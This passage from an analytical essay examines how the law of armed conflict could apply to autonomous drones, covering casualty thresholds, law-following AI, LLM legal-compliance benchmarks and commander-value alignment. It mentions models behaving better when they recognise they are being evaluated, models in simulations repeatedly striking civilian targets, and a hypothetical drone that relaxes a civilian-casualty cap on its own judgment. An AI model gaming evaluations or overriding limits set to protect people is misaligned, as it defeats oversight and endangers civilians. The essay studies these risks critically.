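Zeskind also argues that two strikes can look the same from the air but differ in law because of facts that nobody can observe on the battlefield. For example, a bridge may have great military value the night before an army crosses it and very little a day later.

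Lawyers deal with the vagueness by asking what a "reasonable military commander" would have decided. The phrase became prominent in 2000, when a committee reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN's war crimes tribunal. The committee observed that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh civilian deaths differently, and suggested using the judgment of a reasonable commander. It also gave two easy cases. An army may not bomb a refugee camp just because people there are knitting socks for soldiers, but it may bomb an ammunition dump even though a farmer is ploughing nearby. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive casualties.

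This standard gives no protection to an attacker who didn't bother to look or who thought civilian lives were worth nothing. But the test still depends on the word "excessive", and reasonable commanders disagree about what is excessive, so the standard allows a range of answers. A judge only has to decide whether a strike fell outside that range. In a criminal case the bar is higher, because the statute of the International Criminal Court covers only harm that is "clearly excessive". A drone, however, has to act at a particular point inside the range, and whoever picks that point makes a value judgment that the law leaves open.

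### The numbers that armies use

Officers need to know which strikes they may approve, so American planners have used a "non-combatant casualty value", the number of civilian deaths they expect from a strike. According to Drinkall, who relies on the legal scholar Gregory McNeal's 2014 study of leaked documents and testimony, a strike with a value of 30 counted as high-collateral during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or the president. For urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008, the reported figure was 35. These thresholds determined who could approve a strike, but a strike below them could still be illegal.

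The Israeli figures come from a press investigation of Lavender, an AI system that marks people as suspected militants. *+972 Magazine* published it in April 2024 with the Hebrew site Local Call, based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. Two of them said that in the first weeks of the Gaza war the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas member marked by Lavender, and that it had several times accepted more than 100 for a battalion or brigade commander. The army replied that it assessed every target individually and did not carry out strikes whose expected collateral damage was excessive. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

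In December 2024 the *New York Times* reported that an order of 7 October 2023 had allowed mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. It reported that in earlier wars in Gaza, officers could approve many strikes only if they expected no civilian harm, while for others the limit was sometimes five civilians and seldom reached ten. The newspaper had interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped choose or strike targets. This time the army acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack, but it maintained that its forces had followed the law throughout a conflict it called unprecedented.

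Most of these sources are anonymous, and the figure of 100 applies to a handful of strikes. Still, two investigations arrived at 20, and the army conceded in its second answer that it had loosened the rules. The American figure of 30 and the Israeli figure of 20 applied to different decisions, so they don't show that the Americans were more permissive. At the American figure, the field commander could no longer make the decision, whatever the target, while the Israeli figure reportedly applied to ordinary fighters and to decisions by mid-ranking officers. Drinkall also warns that such thresholds depend on the theatre, the period and the mission.

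The figures show how far a state can move its limit while the treaties stay the same. According to the *Times*, the Israeli limit rose in one day from somewhere between zero and ten to 20. A drone that followed its owner's reading of the law would have become less cautious just as fast, and its owner could still have called it lawful.

### How much doubt is too much

Distinction also leaves open how certain the drone must be about a target, though it looks more like a yes-or-no matter. Under Additional Protocol I, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Taken literally, this would set the drone's identification threshold at 1, and it would never fire at anyone, but no army reads the rule that way.

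When Britain joined the protocol, it declared that the rule applies only when substantial doubt remains after an assessment, and that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his own troops. The United States went further in the 2016 edition of its *Law of War Manual*, which denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. The Pentagon reversed this in July 2023, and the manual now tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. Israel's Supreme Court held in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings that the army needs well-founded information before it treats a civilian as taking part in hostilities, and that when in doubt it must verify carefully before attacking.

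None of these rules contains a probability. The Lieber Institute review compares the required certainty to "probable cause" in criminal law, which American lawyers also refuse to express as a percentage, and calls any figure in a weapon "high-stakes guesswork". An engineer could defend either 0.8 or 0.99 as the threshold the law requires, although 0.99 gives about 25 times as much weight to mistakenly attacking a civilian.

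So the third premise is true of some rules, but not of the two that matter most when a weapon chooses targets in places where civilians are present.

### A lawful weapon on the wrong side

Even if lawyers agreed on every number, the fourth premise would still face an objection that the philosopher Jeff McMahan develops in *Killing in War* (2009). The law gives an aggressor's soldiers the same permission to kill as it gives the soldiers who resist them. Michael Walzer defends this equality partly by arguing that soldiers on both sides threaten each other. McMahan answers that a person does not lose the right not to be killed merely by posing a threat. A guard who draws a gun on an armed bank robber threatens the robber, but the robber still may not shoot him. Soldiers who resist an unjust invasion are in the guard's position, so the invaders wrong them by killing them, even without harming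 any civilians.

The same objection applies to the proportionality rule, under which military advantage always counts as having some value. An advantage in an unjust war helps to bring about a wrong, and McMahan concludes that soldiers on the unjust side can hardly ever satisfy a moral version of the rule. Even if an aggressor's drone complied fully with the law, all of its killings could be wrong.

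The standard reply is that war needs rules both sides can accept. Almost every army believes its cause is just, or says so, and no court can decide the matter during the fighting. If the law gave only the just side the right to fight, each side would claim that right and deny it to the enemy. Soldiers whom the law already treated as murderers just for fighting would have less reason to take prisoners. McMahan accepts this argument. He separates the morality of war from the law of war, and thinks the law should, for now, keep treating both sides alike.

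That is a good defence of the law, but the fourth premise is still false, because rules that both sides can accept cannot include a judgment about which side should be fighting. The practical consequence for a weapon's designer is smaller than it looks. A drone that checked before firing whether its war was just would in practice get its information from the government that built it.

### Building in only the clear part

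A designer who accepts that the law is definite in some places and vague in others can build the definite rules into the weapon and leave the rest to people. The Australian researchers Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott propose this in *The Humanitarian Imperative for Minimally-Just AI in Weapons* (2021). Their "minimally-just" weapon recognises a short list of things that nobody may attack, such as a Red Cross emblem, a protected site or a person who is surrendering, and calls off the strike when it finds one. People still choose the targets, whereas a "maximally-just" weapon would make the whole range of moral judgments itself.

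This requires much less of the machine than Arkin's governor does, and it can work in a guided missile as well as an autonomous drone. It could also save lives soon. In 2015 an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people, after the crew mistook it for another building. A weapon programmed with the hospital's coordinates might not have fired. An enemy could exploit the scheme by painting red crosses on ammunition trucks, which is illegal but would work until someone changed the software. The larger limitation is that the weapon blocks only clear violations, so it will still carry out a strike if its operators are willing to kill 20 civilians for one junior fighter and no protected emblem is in sight.

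### Machines that read the law

O'Keefe and colleagues are more ambitious. They want AI agents that are loyal to their principals within the law and have a strong built-in motivation to obey it. They use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that breaks the law whenever this serves its principal. In the terms of the alignment debate, their proposal is intent alignment with the law as a side constraint. They would also impose legal duties directly on the agents, which would make Sassòli's statement outdated.

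Earlier writers mostly assumed that programmers would have to translate the law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the law professor Ashley Deeks, who expected that the makers of autonomous weapons would have to encode every applicable rule, since no human could intervene between decision and attack. Language models can instead work from the text of the law. An agent built on one could find the relevant rules, keep up with changes and consult a lawyer in hard cases. But a drone without a radio link couldn't reach a lawyer, even in the hard cases where it would most need advice.

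Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts the legal side of the proposal but doubts the technical side. An agent that follows the letter of the law may find an action that satisfies the words but defeats their purpose. A drone could do this by overestimating the military advantage of every strike, so that very little civilian harm would count as excessive. If the agent follows the spirit of the law instead, it has to work out what a rule is for and apply that purpose to a new situation, which requires the moral judgment that law-following was supposed to avoid. This objection is convincing for proportionality, because that rule consists almost entirely of a judgment.

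Hernandez Delgado also warns of "performative compliance". In experiments, some models have behaved better because they recognised that they were being evaluated, so an agent might obey the law in testing but not in war. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that current training methods cannot guarantee a law-following agent. More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to discuss law-following AI, which is still a new idea. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records their ideas but does not present them as a consensus.

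### Orders as executable clauses

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) returns to the idea of writing rules as code, but applies it to the military's own orders. It would turn the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and the mission plan into legal instruments that a machine can execute. A planner writes the operation order in the usual format and adds clauses, each of which pairs a paragraph of the order with a fixed rule. The rule states a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and who must be notified. An officer's approval works as a signature and is recorded under that officer's name. Before the machine acts, a checking component allows the act, denies it or escalates it to a named commander. For some classes of attack, the plan can require separate approval from several officers.

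Blycha and colleagues use the example of an unarmed search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, where the radio link will probably fail. Four clauses run on a chip inside the drone and stop any manoeuvre that breaks them, with or without a connection. While the drone is out of contact, its authority to continue expires at the limits the plan sets. They leave lethal weapons to a later paper.

The scheme would make it much easier to tell afterwards who authorised what, and under which version of the orders. An expiry date on a weapon's authority is also a sensible safeguard. But a fixed rule about proportionality needs a numerical threshold, and the scheme offers no way to find one. Commander's intent is even harder to write as a fixed rule, because it is meant for situations the planner did not foresee. The natural answer to both problems is to refer the decision to a human, but that requires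 a communications link.

### How language models do on the law

The simplest test is whether a model refuses to help with a war crime. Mavi and colleagues wrote 322 prompts asking for help breaking the 161 customary rules, including a request for ways to disguise fighters as civilians, and gave them to eight models from late 2024 and early 2025. A majority vote of three language-model judgments determined whether each answer was a refusal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every prompt. Mistral Large had the lowest refusal rate, 88.8%, answering 36 prompts. Few models reliably explained their refusals; o3-mini refused 99% of the prompts but gave a reason for only 8%. Adding an instruction that mentioned the law raised that figure to 32%, and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 25% to 98%. All the prompts asked for blatant violations, so the scores don't measure how models handle close calls on proportionality.

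In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) test models on scenarios closer to real decisions. They built 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked nine models for a course of action. Three military lawyers turned the law into checklists, including one for proportionality based on past cases, and three language models used the checklists to mark the answers. The compliance score is the share of legal constraints that a model's answers met.

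| Model | Legal compliance | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38% of the total, while attacks on protected sites made up 27%. The large commercial models made most of their errors in subtle cases, while the small ones often approved strikes on hospitals without accounting for their legal protection.

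The small models matter most for a weapon that operates out of contact, because it has to carry its own software. Li and colleagues ran them on a gaming laptop to simulate onboard hardware, then compressed them to save memory and time. At the strongest compression, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 31.0% to 7.5%, and it still took an average of 17 seconds to reach a decision. Small models improve quickly and a drone could carry better hardware, so these figures will become outdated. The trade-off between a model's size and its compliance with the law may last longer.

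There are reasons to treat the exact scores with caution. The three judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the models tested and ranked first, second and fourth. Li and colleagues date the tests to January and February 2026, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5.4 Pro until March. The commercial models refused every scenario from the Arab-Israeli conflict and none from the former Soviet Union, which suggests that they could still recognise some conflicts with the names removed. The proportionality rule is also still vague even with a checklist, which relies on the judgment of the three lawyers who wrote it, so a high score shows agreement with them.

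Drinkall simulated crises in which one model played six invented nations for 14 turns, choosing from 30 possible actions that included strikes on civilian targets. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 each went through 30 simulations, and all three attacked civilian objects. LLaMA 3.1 did so an average of 3.47 times per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 did so 0.90 times. Drinkall had assigned an expected number of civilian deaths to each strike on a civilian or dual-use target, and the average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. These were old, general-purpose models acting as governments, so the absolute numbers are a poor guide to how a future weapon would behave. The nearly fourfold difference between two models in the same situations is more informative, because a ministry that picks one of them is also picking a level of risk to civilians, probably without having discussed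 it.

### What the law settles at the bridge

Under the law of armed conflict, the drone may attack the four people in the truck if they are fighters, even though they are not shooting at anyone yet. It must give some weight to the bystanders' lives, so the cost *c* of a civilian death cannot be zero. The drone must call off the strike if its sensors show children in the back of the truck. These rules apply whether the commander is defending the bridge or has invaded the country to seize it.

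The 10% chance of civilians in the truck is harder to judge. A British lawyer would ask whether it amounts to substantial doubt, and an American lawyer would ask whether the information indicates a military objective. Either lawyer could plausibly answer yes or no.

The drone's choice also depends on which expected deaths are counted under proportionality. In the scoring version of the case, every strike carried an extra 0.4 expected civilian deaths because of who might be in the truck. A lawyer may prefer to treat that risk under distinction and count only the bystanders under proportionality. Striking at once then scores 9 − 2*c*, and waiting scores 0.6 × (9 − 0.2*c*), or 5.4 − 0.12*c*. The drone now waits if *c* is between about 1.9 and 45, rather than between about 1.76 and 15. With *c* at 20, it holds fire under the first method and plans to strike after waiting under the second, and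 the treaties do not specify which method is correct.

Waiting the 90 seconds would spare most of the bystanders, but the duty of precaution requires only feasible precautions. States generally understand "feasible" to mean practicable given both military and humanitarian considerations, and a 40% chance of losing the truck is a military consideration. The commander should almost certainly wait if the bridge is minor, but a reasonable commander might not wait if an army depends on it.

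A minimally-just drone would find no emblem and no raised hands, so it would follow its orders. A drone with executable clauses would apply whatever limit the commander had signed. The law of armed conflict restricts attacks but never requires one, so holding fire is lawful in every version of the case, and any reason to strike the truck has to come from the commander.

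## Should the weapon follow its commander?

The drone would strike the truck because its commander wants it to, so it seems natural to let him decide how long it waits and how many bystanders it may endanger. But he is also following orders, and much of what he wants comes from his superiors.

### How intent travels down

The government decides what the war is for, and may, for instance, want good relations afterwards with the people across the river. A headquarters turns that policy into rules of engagement. The brigade commander then states an intent, such as holding the bridge until Thursday so that the division can withdraw across it. The commander on the spot writes an order to stop enemy vehicles on the east road. Each level can narrow what the levels above allow but cannot widen it. The drone gets the order, which is the shortest of these texts and leaves out most of the reasons.

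Mission command leaves subordinates to work out how to reach a goal, so commanders also explain the reasons for it. Hepworth and colleagues trace the approach to the Prussian army of about 150 years ago. NATO has adopted it as its command philosophy, although Western armies differ considerably in how far they practise it. The Australian term for what subordinates are expected to show is "disciplined initiative", which means they depart from the plan when that serves its purpose but stay within the commander's limits.

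Suppose the division crosses early and its engineers blow up the bridge behind it. A lieutenant with orders to stop trucks on the east road would see that there was nothing left to protect and let trucks through. To do the same, a drone would need access to the purpose of its order, and it would have to detect that the bridge was gone and infer that the order no longer served that purpose. It would also have to distinguish the limits it could relax from those it could not. A lieutenant might have a good reason to ignore a minimum altitude, which protects the drone, but she should not ignore a cap on civilian deaths just because the bridge matters, since that cap protects other people. Commanders seldom spell out this difference in their orders, because soldiers learn it from training and working together.

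### The argument from responsibility

The main argument for following the commander is that he is responsible for what the weapon does. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, compares him to the captain of an American warship, who is responsible for a negligent collision even if she was asleep in her cabin. It was her job to build a crew that could act responsibly without her. Similarly, a commander who sends out a machine delegates the attack but remains responsible for it.

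The conclusion about the weapon's values also depends on the premise that people should answer only for what they have the authority to direct. If the drone acted on an engineer's idea of acceptable harm, the commander would take the blame for the engineer's decision. So the drone should act on the commander's judgment.

This conclusion is stronger than the premises allow. The captain needs to know roughly what her crew will do, and to be able to give them orders and remove those she cannot rely on, but she does not need them to share her values. Likewise, a commander can answer for a drone with a cautious setting that somebody else chose, if he knows the setting and can leave the drone on the ground. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a person deciding whether to delegate should weigh an agent's values against its accuracy and the actions available to it.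 A drone that is a little more cautious than the commander could serve his purposes better than one that copied his values, if it were much better at telling farm trucks from army trucks.

The argument does show that the person who sets the drone's values should have to answer for them. Filler worries most that commanders will use the drone to avoid this responsibility. In what he calls a "moral car wash," senior leaders plead that they lacked knowledge or control, and the blame falls on operators who had no practical way to intervene. Aligning the drone more closely with its commander would not prevent this, but requiring whoever chooses each setting to sign for it might.

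#### Opacity and speed

A commander finds it harder to direct the actions he is responsible for when the weapon carrying them out is opaque. Filler replies that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, and that a machine can at least record what information it used and which options it rejected. Such a record is useful for investigating a strike, but it helps less before launch, when the commander needs to anticipate what the weapon will do. If he has worked with a lieutenant for a year, he can guess what she will do, or ask her.

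Filler accepts that the commander must be able to foresee the weapon's effects, and he thinks a simple, predictable weapon may be ethically preferable to an advanced one that nobody understands. He gives the example of software trained to recognise hostile behaviour in cities. The same behaviour may be ordinary civilian activity in the countryside, so the software can work as specified and still flag the wrong people. Filler blames the person who relied on the software's certificate. That seems right, but the commander's fault here is launching the weapon, and his responsibility doesn't make the weapon act on his judgment.

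Speed causes a different problem, because the commander cannot judge each attack if the weapon must react within seconds. Filler answers that the commander exercises his judgment earlier, when he chooses the types of target and the limits. This works for missile interception over the sea, where one attack is much like another. On a road, the commander must decide in advance how much risk to bystanders he would accept to attack a truck, before he has seen the truck or knows who will be near it. At the bridge, 90 seconds might be long enough to ask him, if the drone had a radio link.

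### Meaningful human command

In April 2026, Hepworth and colleagues proposed a standard for weapons that may lose contact with their commanders. It would replace the popular standard of "meaningful human control", under which a person oversees a system directly and can intervene. That oversight requires a communications link, which an enemy can jam, and waiting for a person slows the machine down. Under the proposed standard, "meaningful human command", the commander states an intent and the risk he accepts, and the machine works out the rest within limits that testers have certified. The machine would also have the equivalent of a rank, to indicate how much initiative it may take.

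The name comes from a 2023 paper by Kate Devitt, whose proposal was more restrictive. Her "advance control directives" would give the weapon a set of well-bounded actions for a range of scenarios. She modelled them on the instructions patients leave for their doctors.

Hepworth and colleagues explain their version with a story about an unarmed robotic vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle offers the commander three routes, and he picks a partly covered one. He tells it to put concealment before speed, and to send him a message and a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. When the vehicle raises too much dust, it slows down, which adds 2–3% to the journey and is within its authority. Then it meets a fallen tree, and the way round adds 7%. Its message about this fails to get through, so it takes the detour without waiting for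 an answer. The commander approves when he hears about it.

In 2020 the analyst Robert Bunker assessed which principles of mission command apply to machines. He answered yes for accepting risk, no for mutual trust, and "yes and no" for shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four mixed answers to yes, with qualifications for understanding and initiative. Their story only weakly supports this, since they invented both the vehicle and its good judgment. They also concede that researchers have measured only how well people understand machines, and have not defined what it means for a machine to understand its commander. Soldiers may overestimate how much the machine understands. In another of their examples, a supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant, which looks like loyalty but results from a quirk in its reward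 function.

Hepworth and colleagues intend the proposal for all military AI, including weapons, but the vehicle example is less reassuring when applied to weapons. The 5% limit was a means of getting the soldier to hospital safely, and exceeding it did no harm. For the armed drone, the corresponding limit could be a cap of one expected civilian death. If the drone reasoned as the vehicle did (the link is down, the purpose is clear and the limit prevents me from achieving it), it could strike at once and kill an expected 2.4 civilians. An armed version would need a list of limits that the machine may never relax, however clear the intent.

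#### Intent that has gone out of date

A weapon may also interpret its commander's wishes perfectly but act on them after they have changed. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) defines the alignment of a military system as consistency with the goals, ethical constraints and rules of engagement that human commanders set. One of its examples is a loitering munition (a weapon that circles until it finds a target) that must respect a cease-fire. If the cease-fire begins after launch, a munition without a communications link cannot receive the new orders.

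People can also keep following outdated orders. The Japanese lieutenant Hiroo Onoda went on fighting in the Philippines until 1974 because he believed the news of Japan's surrender was an enemy trick. He gave up when his former commander travelled to the island and cancelled his orders. Onoda was loyal and resourceful, and both qualities made his outdated orders more dangerous.

The usual remedy is an expiry time, after which the weapon returns or disarms itself. It should arguably be allowed less initiative even before then, because the older the commander's intent is, the more likely it is that something has changed. Losing contact is therefore a reason for a weapon to do less. In the story of the fallen tree, the vehicle gains freedom when it loses contact, which makes sense because it is an ambulance and its purpose will hardly change during the journey.

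### Matching a particular commander

So far, the commander's values have been ones he could state. But orders leave a lot out, and two good officers can sign the same order while disagreeing about how many bystander deaths destroying the bridge would justify. DARPA (2022) announced a programme, In the Moment, which tries to match algorithms to trusted human decision-makers in fields where such disagreements have no agreed right answer. Engineers usually test software against correct answers. Because there are none here, the programme instead measures the traits that shape a person's decisions, builds a system with the same traits, and tests whether people will delegate to it. The aim goes beyond giving advice. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, quote a description of algorithms that can take on "human-off-the-loop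 decision-making responsibilities".

The programme began with battlefield triage, in which a medic with too many casualties has to choose whom to treat first.

#### Steering a model

Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, published an early dataset of 62 triage scenarios. Each tests one of six attributes:

- sticking to protocol
- fairness
- risk aversion
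- staying with current patients
- moral desert, which means favouring patients who behaved well
- utilitarianism, which here means trying to save the most people

Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios and labelled the possible answers as high or low on the attribute.

To steer a model towards high fairness, for example, Hu and colleagues gave it a prompt that defined fairness and described how a very fair person decides. They asked it five times with this prompt and five times with the opposite one, counting answers to the first as votes for a choice and answers to the second as votes against it. The table shows how accurately the models chose the answer with the requested label, as the harmonic mean of their accuracy for high and low targets.

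| Model | No steering | Prompt only | Prompt and weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 41.3% | 42.1% | 42.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.1% | 63.0% | 81.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.9% | 56.8% | 73.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 43.8% | 74.7% | 84.3% |

These models and their scores are now long out of date. The test was also fairly easy, because the scenario writers meant the labels to be obvious to people. It shows that a model can recognise the fair answer and give it on request, but not that it can decide as a particular medic would.

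*ALIGN* (2025) shows the effect of steering in one case. A thief and the person who tried to stop him are both hurt, and the thief's injuries are worse. Without steering, the model prioritizes the thief. When steered towards moral desert, it prioritizes the other person. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) describes a way to set several attributes at once. A language model scores every option on every attribute, and a simple calculation picks the option closest to the target profile. Six attributes with seven levels each give 117,649 possible profiles. The tests of this method used general benchmarks rather than triage.

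#### Do medics trust a system that decides as they do?

Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, compared systems with people. They measured how strongly each participant favoured saving the most lives and how strongly they favoured patients who would recover well. Because nobody is perfectly consistent, they represented each attribute as a probability distribution over the person's choices. They measured how far this distribution was from the system's using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

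In a first full trial with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, a closer match did not significantly predict trust for either attribute. Cohn and colleagues then added injury scores to make the scenarios clearer and changed how they built the distributions. After these changes, a closer match predicted trust and willingness to delegate, but only for saving the most lives. When they rescored the same answers with a method calibrated on a larger group, a closer match on the second attribute also predicted both. Each change was reasonable, but repeatedly adjusting a method until it works makes a chance finding more likely, so the last result needs to be tested with new participants.

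McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report some of that evidence from 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics. They used four attributes: favouring patients who were not to blame, favouring one's own unit, protecting oneself, and searching for more casualties instead of staying with current ones. Steered systems came significantly closer to the target than unsteered ones on all four. Participants trusted closer matches more, but the correlation was only about 0.22, which accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. When they had to choose between a matched system and an unsteered one, they picked the matched one 85% of the time. Both results can be true if most people slightly prefer the matched system.

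Civilians react similarly. Smith and colleagues showed triage decisions to 263 people with no medical training. The participants' odds of giving a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when the system had chosen as they would have. In an October 2025 trial at Colchester and Brize Norton, British medics judged a "medic" and learned only afterwards that it was AI. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by Dstl, the British defence laboratory, describes the trial but gives no results.

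So the techniques can move a model towards a chosen profile, and people trust decision-makers at least a little more when they share their way of deciding. Neither finding means that the decisions are good. A medic who favours his own unit will tend to trust a system that does too, but the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers receive treatment. A system that matched this medic would break the law if it treated a lightly wounded comrade before a dying prisoner.

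#### From triage to targeting

Cohn and colleagues say that their methods also apply to rules of engagement, but all their studies concern triage. The programme's second phase, which began in April 2025, extends the work to cybersecurity, according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* by Kitware, one of the contractors. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025), which received money from the programme, reports an attempt to match people's choices of health insurance. Like the triage and cybersecurity work, it does not involve choosing whom to kill.

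Targeting is likely to be harder than triage for several reasons. The triage scenarios describe the patients and their injuries, while the drone has to estimate who is in the truck. Unlike patients, an enemy could try to exploit the commander's profile, for example by keeping bystanders near a target after learning that the commander always waits for them to leave. The programme also looks for decisions on which experts disagree, and DARPA (2025) excludes tasks with a clear right or wrong answer. Targeting has many clearly wrong answers, such as bombing a hospital full of patients, so a commander's profile could at most guide the choice among lawful options.

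Cohn and colleagues also estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 decisions per person for each scenario, though they used far fewer. A commander might have to judge dozens of imaginary roads before a drone could copy how he judges one kind of road.

Finally, the commander may not want a perfect match. His intent is what he wants the drone to do, which can be better than what he tends to do himself. Cohn and colleagues score a system against the whole spread of a person's choices, including outliers. If a tired commander answered carelessly about three roads out of ten, the drone with the best score would also be careless about three in ten.

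### Two commanders at the bridge

Suppose two majors, Reed and Marsh, would give the drone the same order. Reed counts a civilian death as a loss *c* of 1 and Marsh counts it as 5, on the scale where stopping the fighters is worth 10. The options score as follows.

| Commander | Strike now | Wait, then strike | Hold fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reed (*c* = 1) | 6.6 | 5.04 | 0 |
| Marsh (*c* = 5) | −3 | 3.6 | 0 |

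Reed's drone strikes at once, while Marsh's waits. The expected number of civilian deaths is 2.4 under Reed and 0.36 under Marsh, so the people on the road face nearly seven times the risk under Reed. If a reasonable commander could choose either option, the law does not determine which major is right. A drone perfectly matched to its commander would reproduce the full difference between the majors, while human subordinates would probably reduce it because soldiers bring some caution of their own.

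Suppose that Reed launches the drone and Marsh takes over his command before the truck appears. If the drone has a link, the responsibility argument supports using Marsh's values, because she will have to answer for the strike. But the drone should not switch to them automatically. In most armies, orders stay in force after a change of command until the new commander changes them, because they come from the post, not the person. A profile of Reed's personality does not come from the post, so it has no such standing. It would be better to attach *c* to the post, as a written setting that each new commander reads and signs.

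The signature matters most when the handover goes the other way, from Marsh to Reed. If the drone adopted Reed's profile automatically, the expected deaths would rise from 0.36 to 2.4 without anyone having decided to allow it. A new commander could be allowed to raise *c* at once but need a superior's approval to lower it.

Without a link, no one can tell the drone that Marsh has taken over. It strikes as Reed wanted, and she has to answer for an attack that by her own values is worse than having no drone at all. Reed could prevent this by launching it with her setting whenever a handover is possible during the flight. If 10 points mean the same to both of them, Reed loses 1.56 points when the drone waits instead of doing what he would have chosen, while Marsh loses 6.6 when it strikes at once. But Reed has no reason of his own to accept his loss, so someone above him would have to order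 him to use her setting.

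## Should the weapon be able to refuse an order?

The drone carries out its orders whether it follows Reed or Marsh, but a human subordinate sometimes has a duty to refuse. If Reed told a lieutenant to shoot the bystanders at the bridge, she would have to disobey him, and a court could convict her of murder if she didn't.

A drone refuses an order when it could do what its commander wants but its software blocks the act as wrong or illegal. Holding fire because confidence in the target is below a required threshold is not refusal, since the threshold is part of the drone's orders.

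### The rule for soldiers

Soldiers must obey lawful orders, and customary law obliges every combatant to disobey a manifestly unlawful one. American law reaches a similar result indirectly. According to Lawfare, soldiers accused of a crime can plead that they were following orders unless they knew the orders were unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. American military law has no exact definition of an unlawful order and no criminal penalty for failing to disobey one, according to another Lawfare article. It instead punishes soldiers for the crime they commit by obeying.

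The best-known explanation of "manifestly" comes from an Israeli military court. In October 1956, border police in the village of Kafr Qasim shot dead nearly fifty Arab citizens on their way home from work. The police had orders to shoot anyone who broke a curfew, and the workers did not know it had begun. The court wrote that a manifestly unlawful order has a black flag flying over it, so anyone can see, without consulting a lawyer, that it is forbidden. American courts applied a similar test to Lieutenant William Calley, who said his captain had ordered him to kill the villagers of My Lai in 1968, which the captain denied. The Military Law Task Force's *Illegal Orders FAQ* (2025), written by American lawyers who advise soldiers, concludes from past cases that a "patently illegal" order means one to commit atrocities.

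Many unlawful orders fall short of this, such as an order to bomb a building when the commander has overestimated its military value. A pilot who carries out that order in good faith usually has a defence, and the commander is held responsible.

One reason for setting the bar so high is that an army cannot function without what Sergio (2026), in *Fulfilment of duty and unlawful orders*, calls "prompt obedience". Another is fairness to soldiers, who have no time in combat for fine legal distinctions, as a War on the Rocks article on Calley observes. Individual service members also lack the information to judge whether an order is legal, according to David French, a former US Army lawyer quoted by Common Dreams (2025). A gunner ordered to shell a school may not know that the children left a month ago and that the enemy now stores ammunition there. The Orders Project (2025), which puts American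 service members in touch with lawyers, warns that they risk punishment both for disobeying a lawful order and for obeying one that turns out to be unlawful.

### What carries over to a machine

A soldier's duty to refuse unlawful orders cannot carry over to a weapon if the law of armed conflict binds only people. But the law could require people to build weapons that refuse the same orders. Those weapons would lack several things that make the rule work for soldiers.

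The threat of punishment discourages soldiers from refusing orders as well as from committing crimes. A private who disobeys a lawful order may go to prison, so he will usually refuse only when he is sure the order is unlawful. Punishment can't deter a machine from either, so an engineer has to decide what level of confidence that an order is unlawful should trigger a refusal.

Officers can also persuade soldiers. For example, a captain can tell a gunner who hesitates to fire on a school that the building is empty. If a drone accepts explanations like this, an honest captain can correct its mistakes, but a dishonest one can deceive it. Soldiers can be deceived too, but they may know the captain or have seen children at the school that morning.

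Finally, a court-martial can establish whether a soldier was right to refuse the order, and its judgment guides other soldiers. After a machine's refusal, engineers would probably look at the records and change the software. If they work for the army whose order the machine refused, they have an incentive to make it refuse less.

Only some of the reasons for a high bar apply to machines. A drone doesn't need protection from an unfair trial, and it could compare an order with a list of prohibitions in milliseconds. However, it may know even less than the gunner about why the order makes sense, and armies need prompt obedience from weapons at least as much as from soldiers. The bar for machines should therefore probably be high too.

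### The case for refusal

The simplest argument for letting a weapon refuse orders is that some orders are plainly criminal, and refusing them prevents the crime. Tests by Mavi and colleagues suggest that language models already have some of the necessary ability, although Hernandez Delgado calls that ability "brittle".

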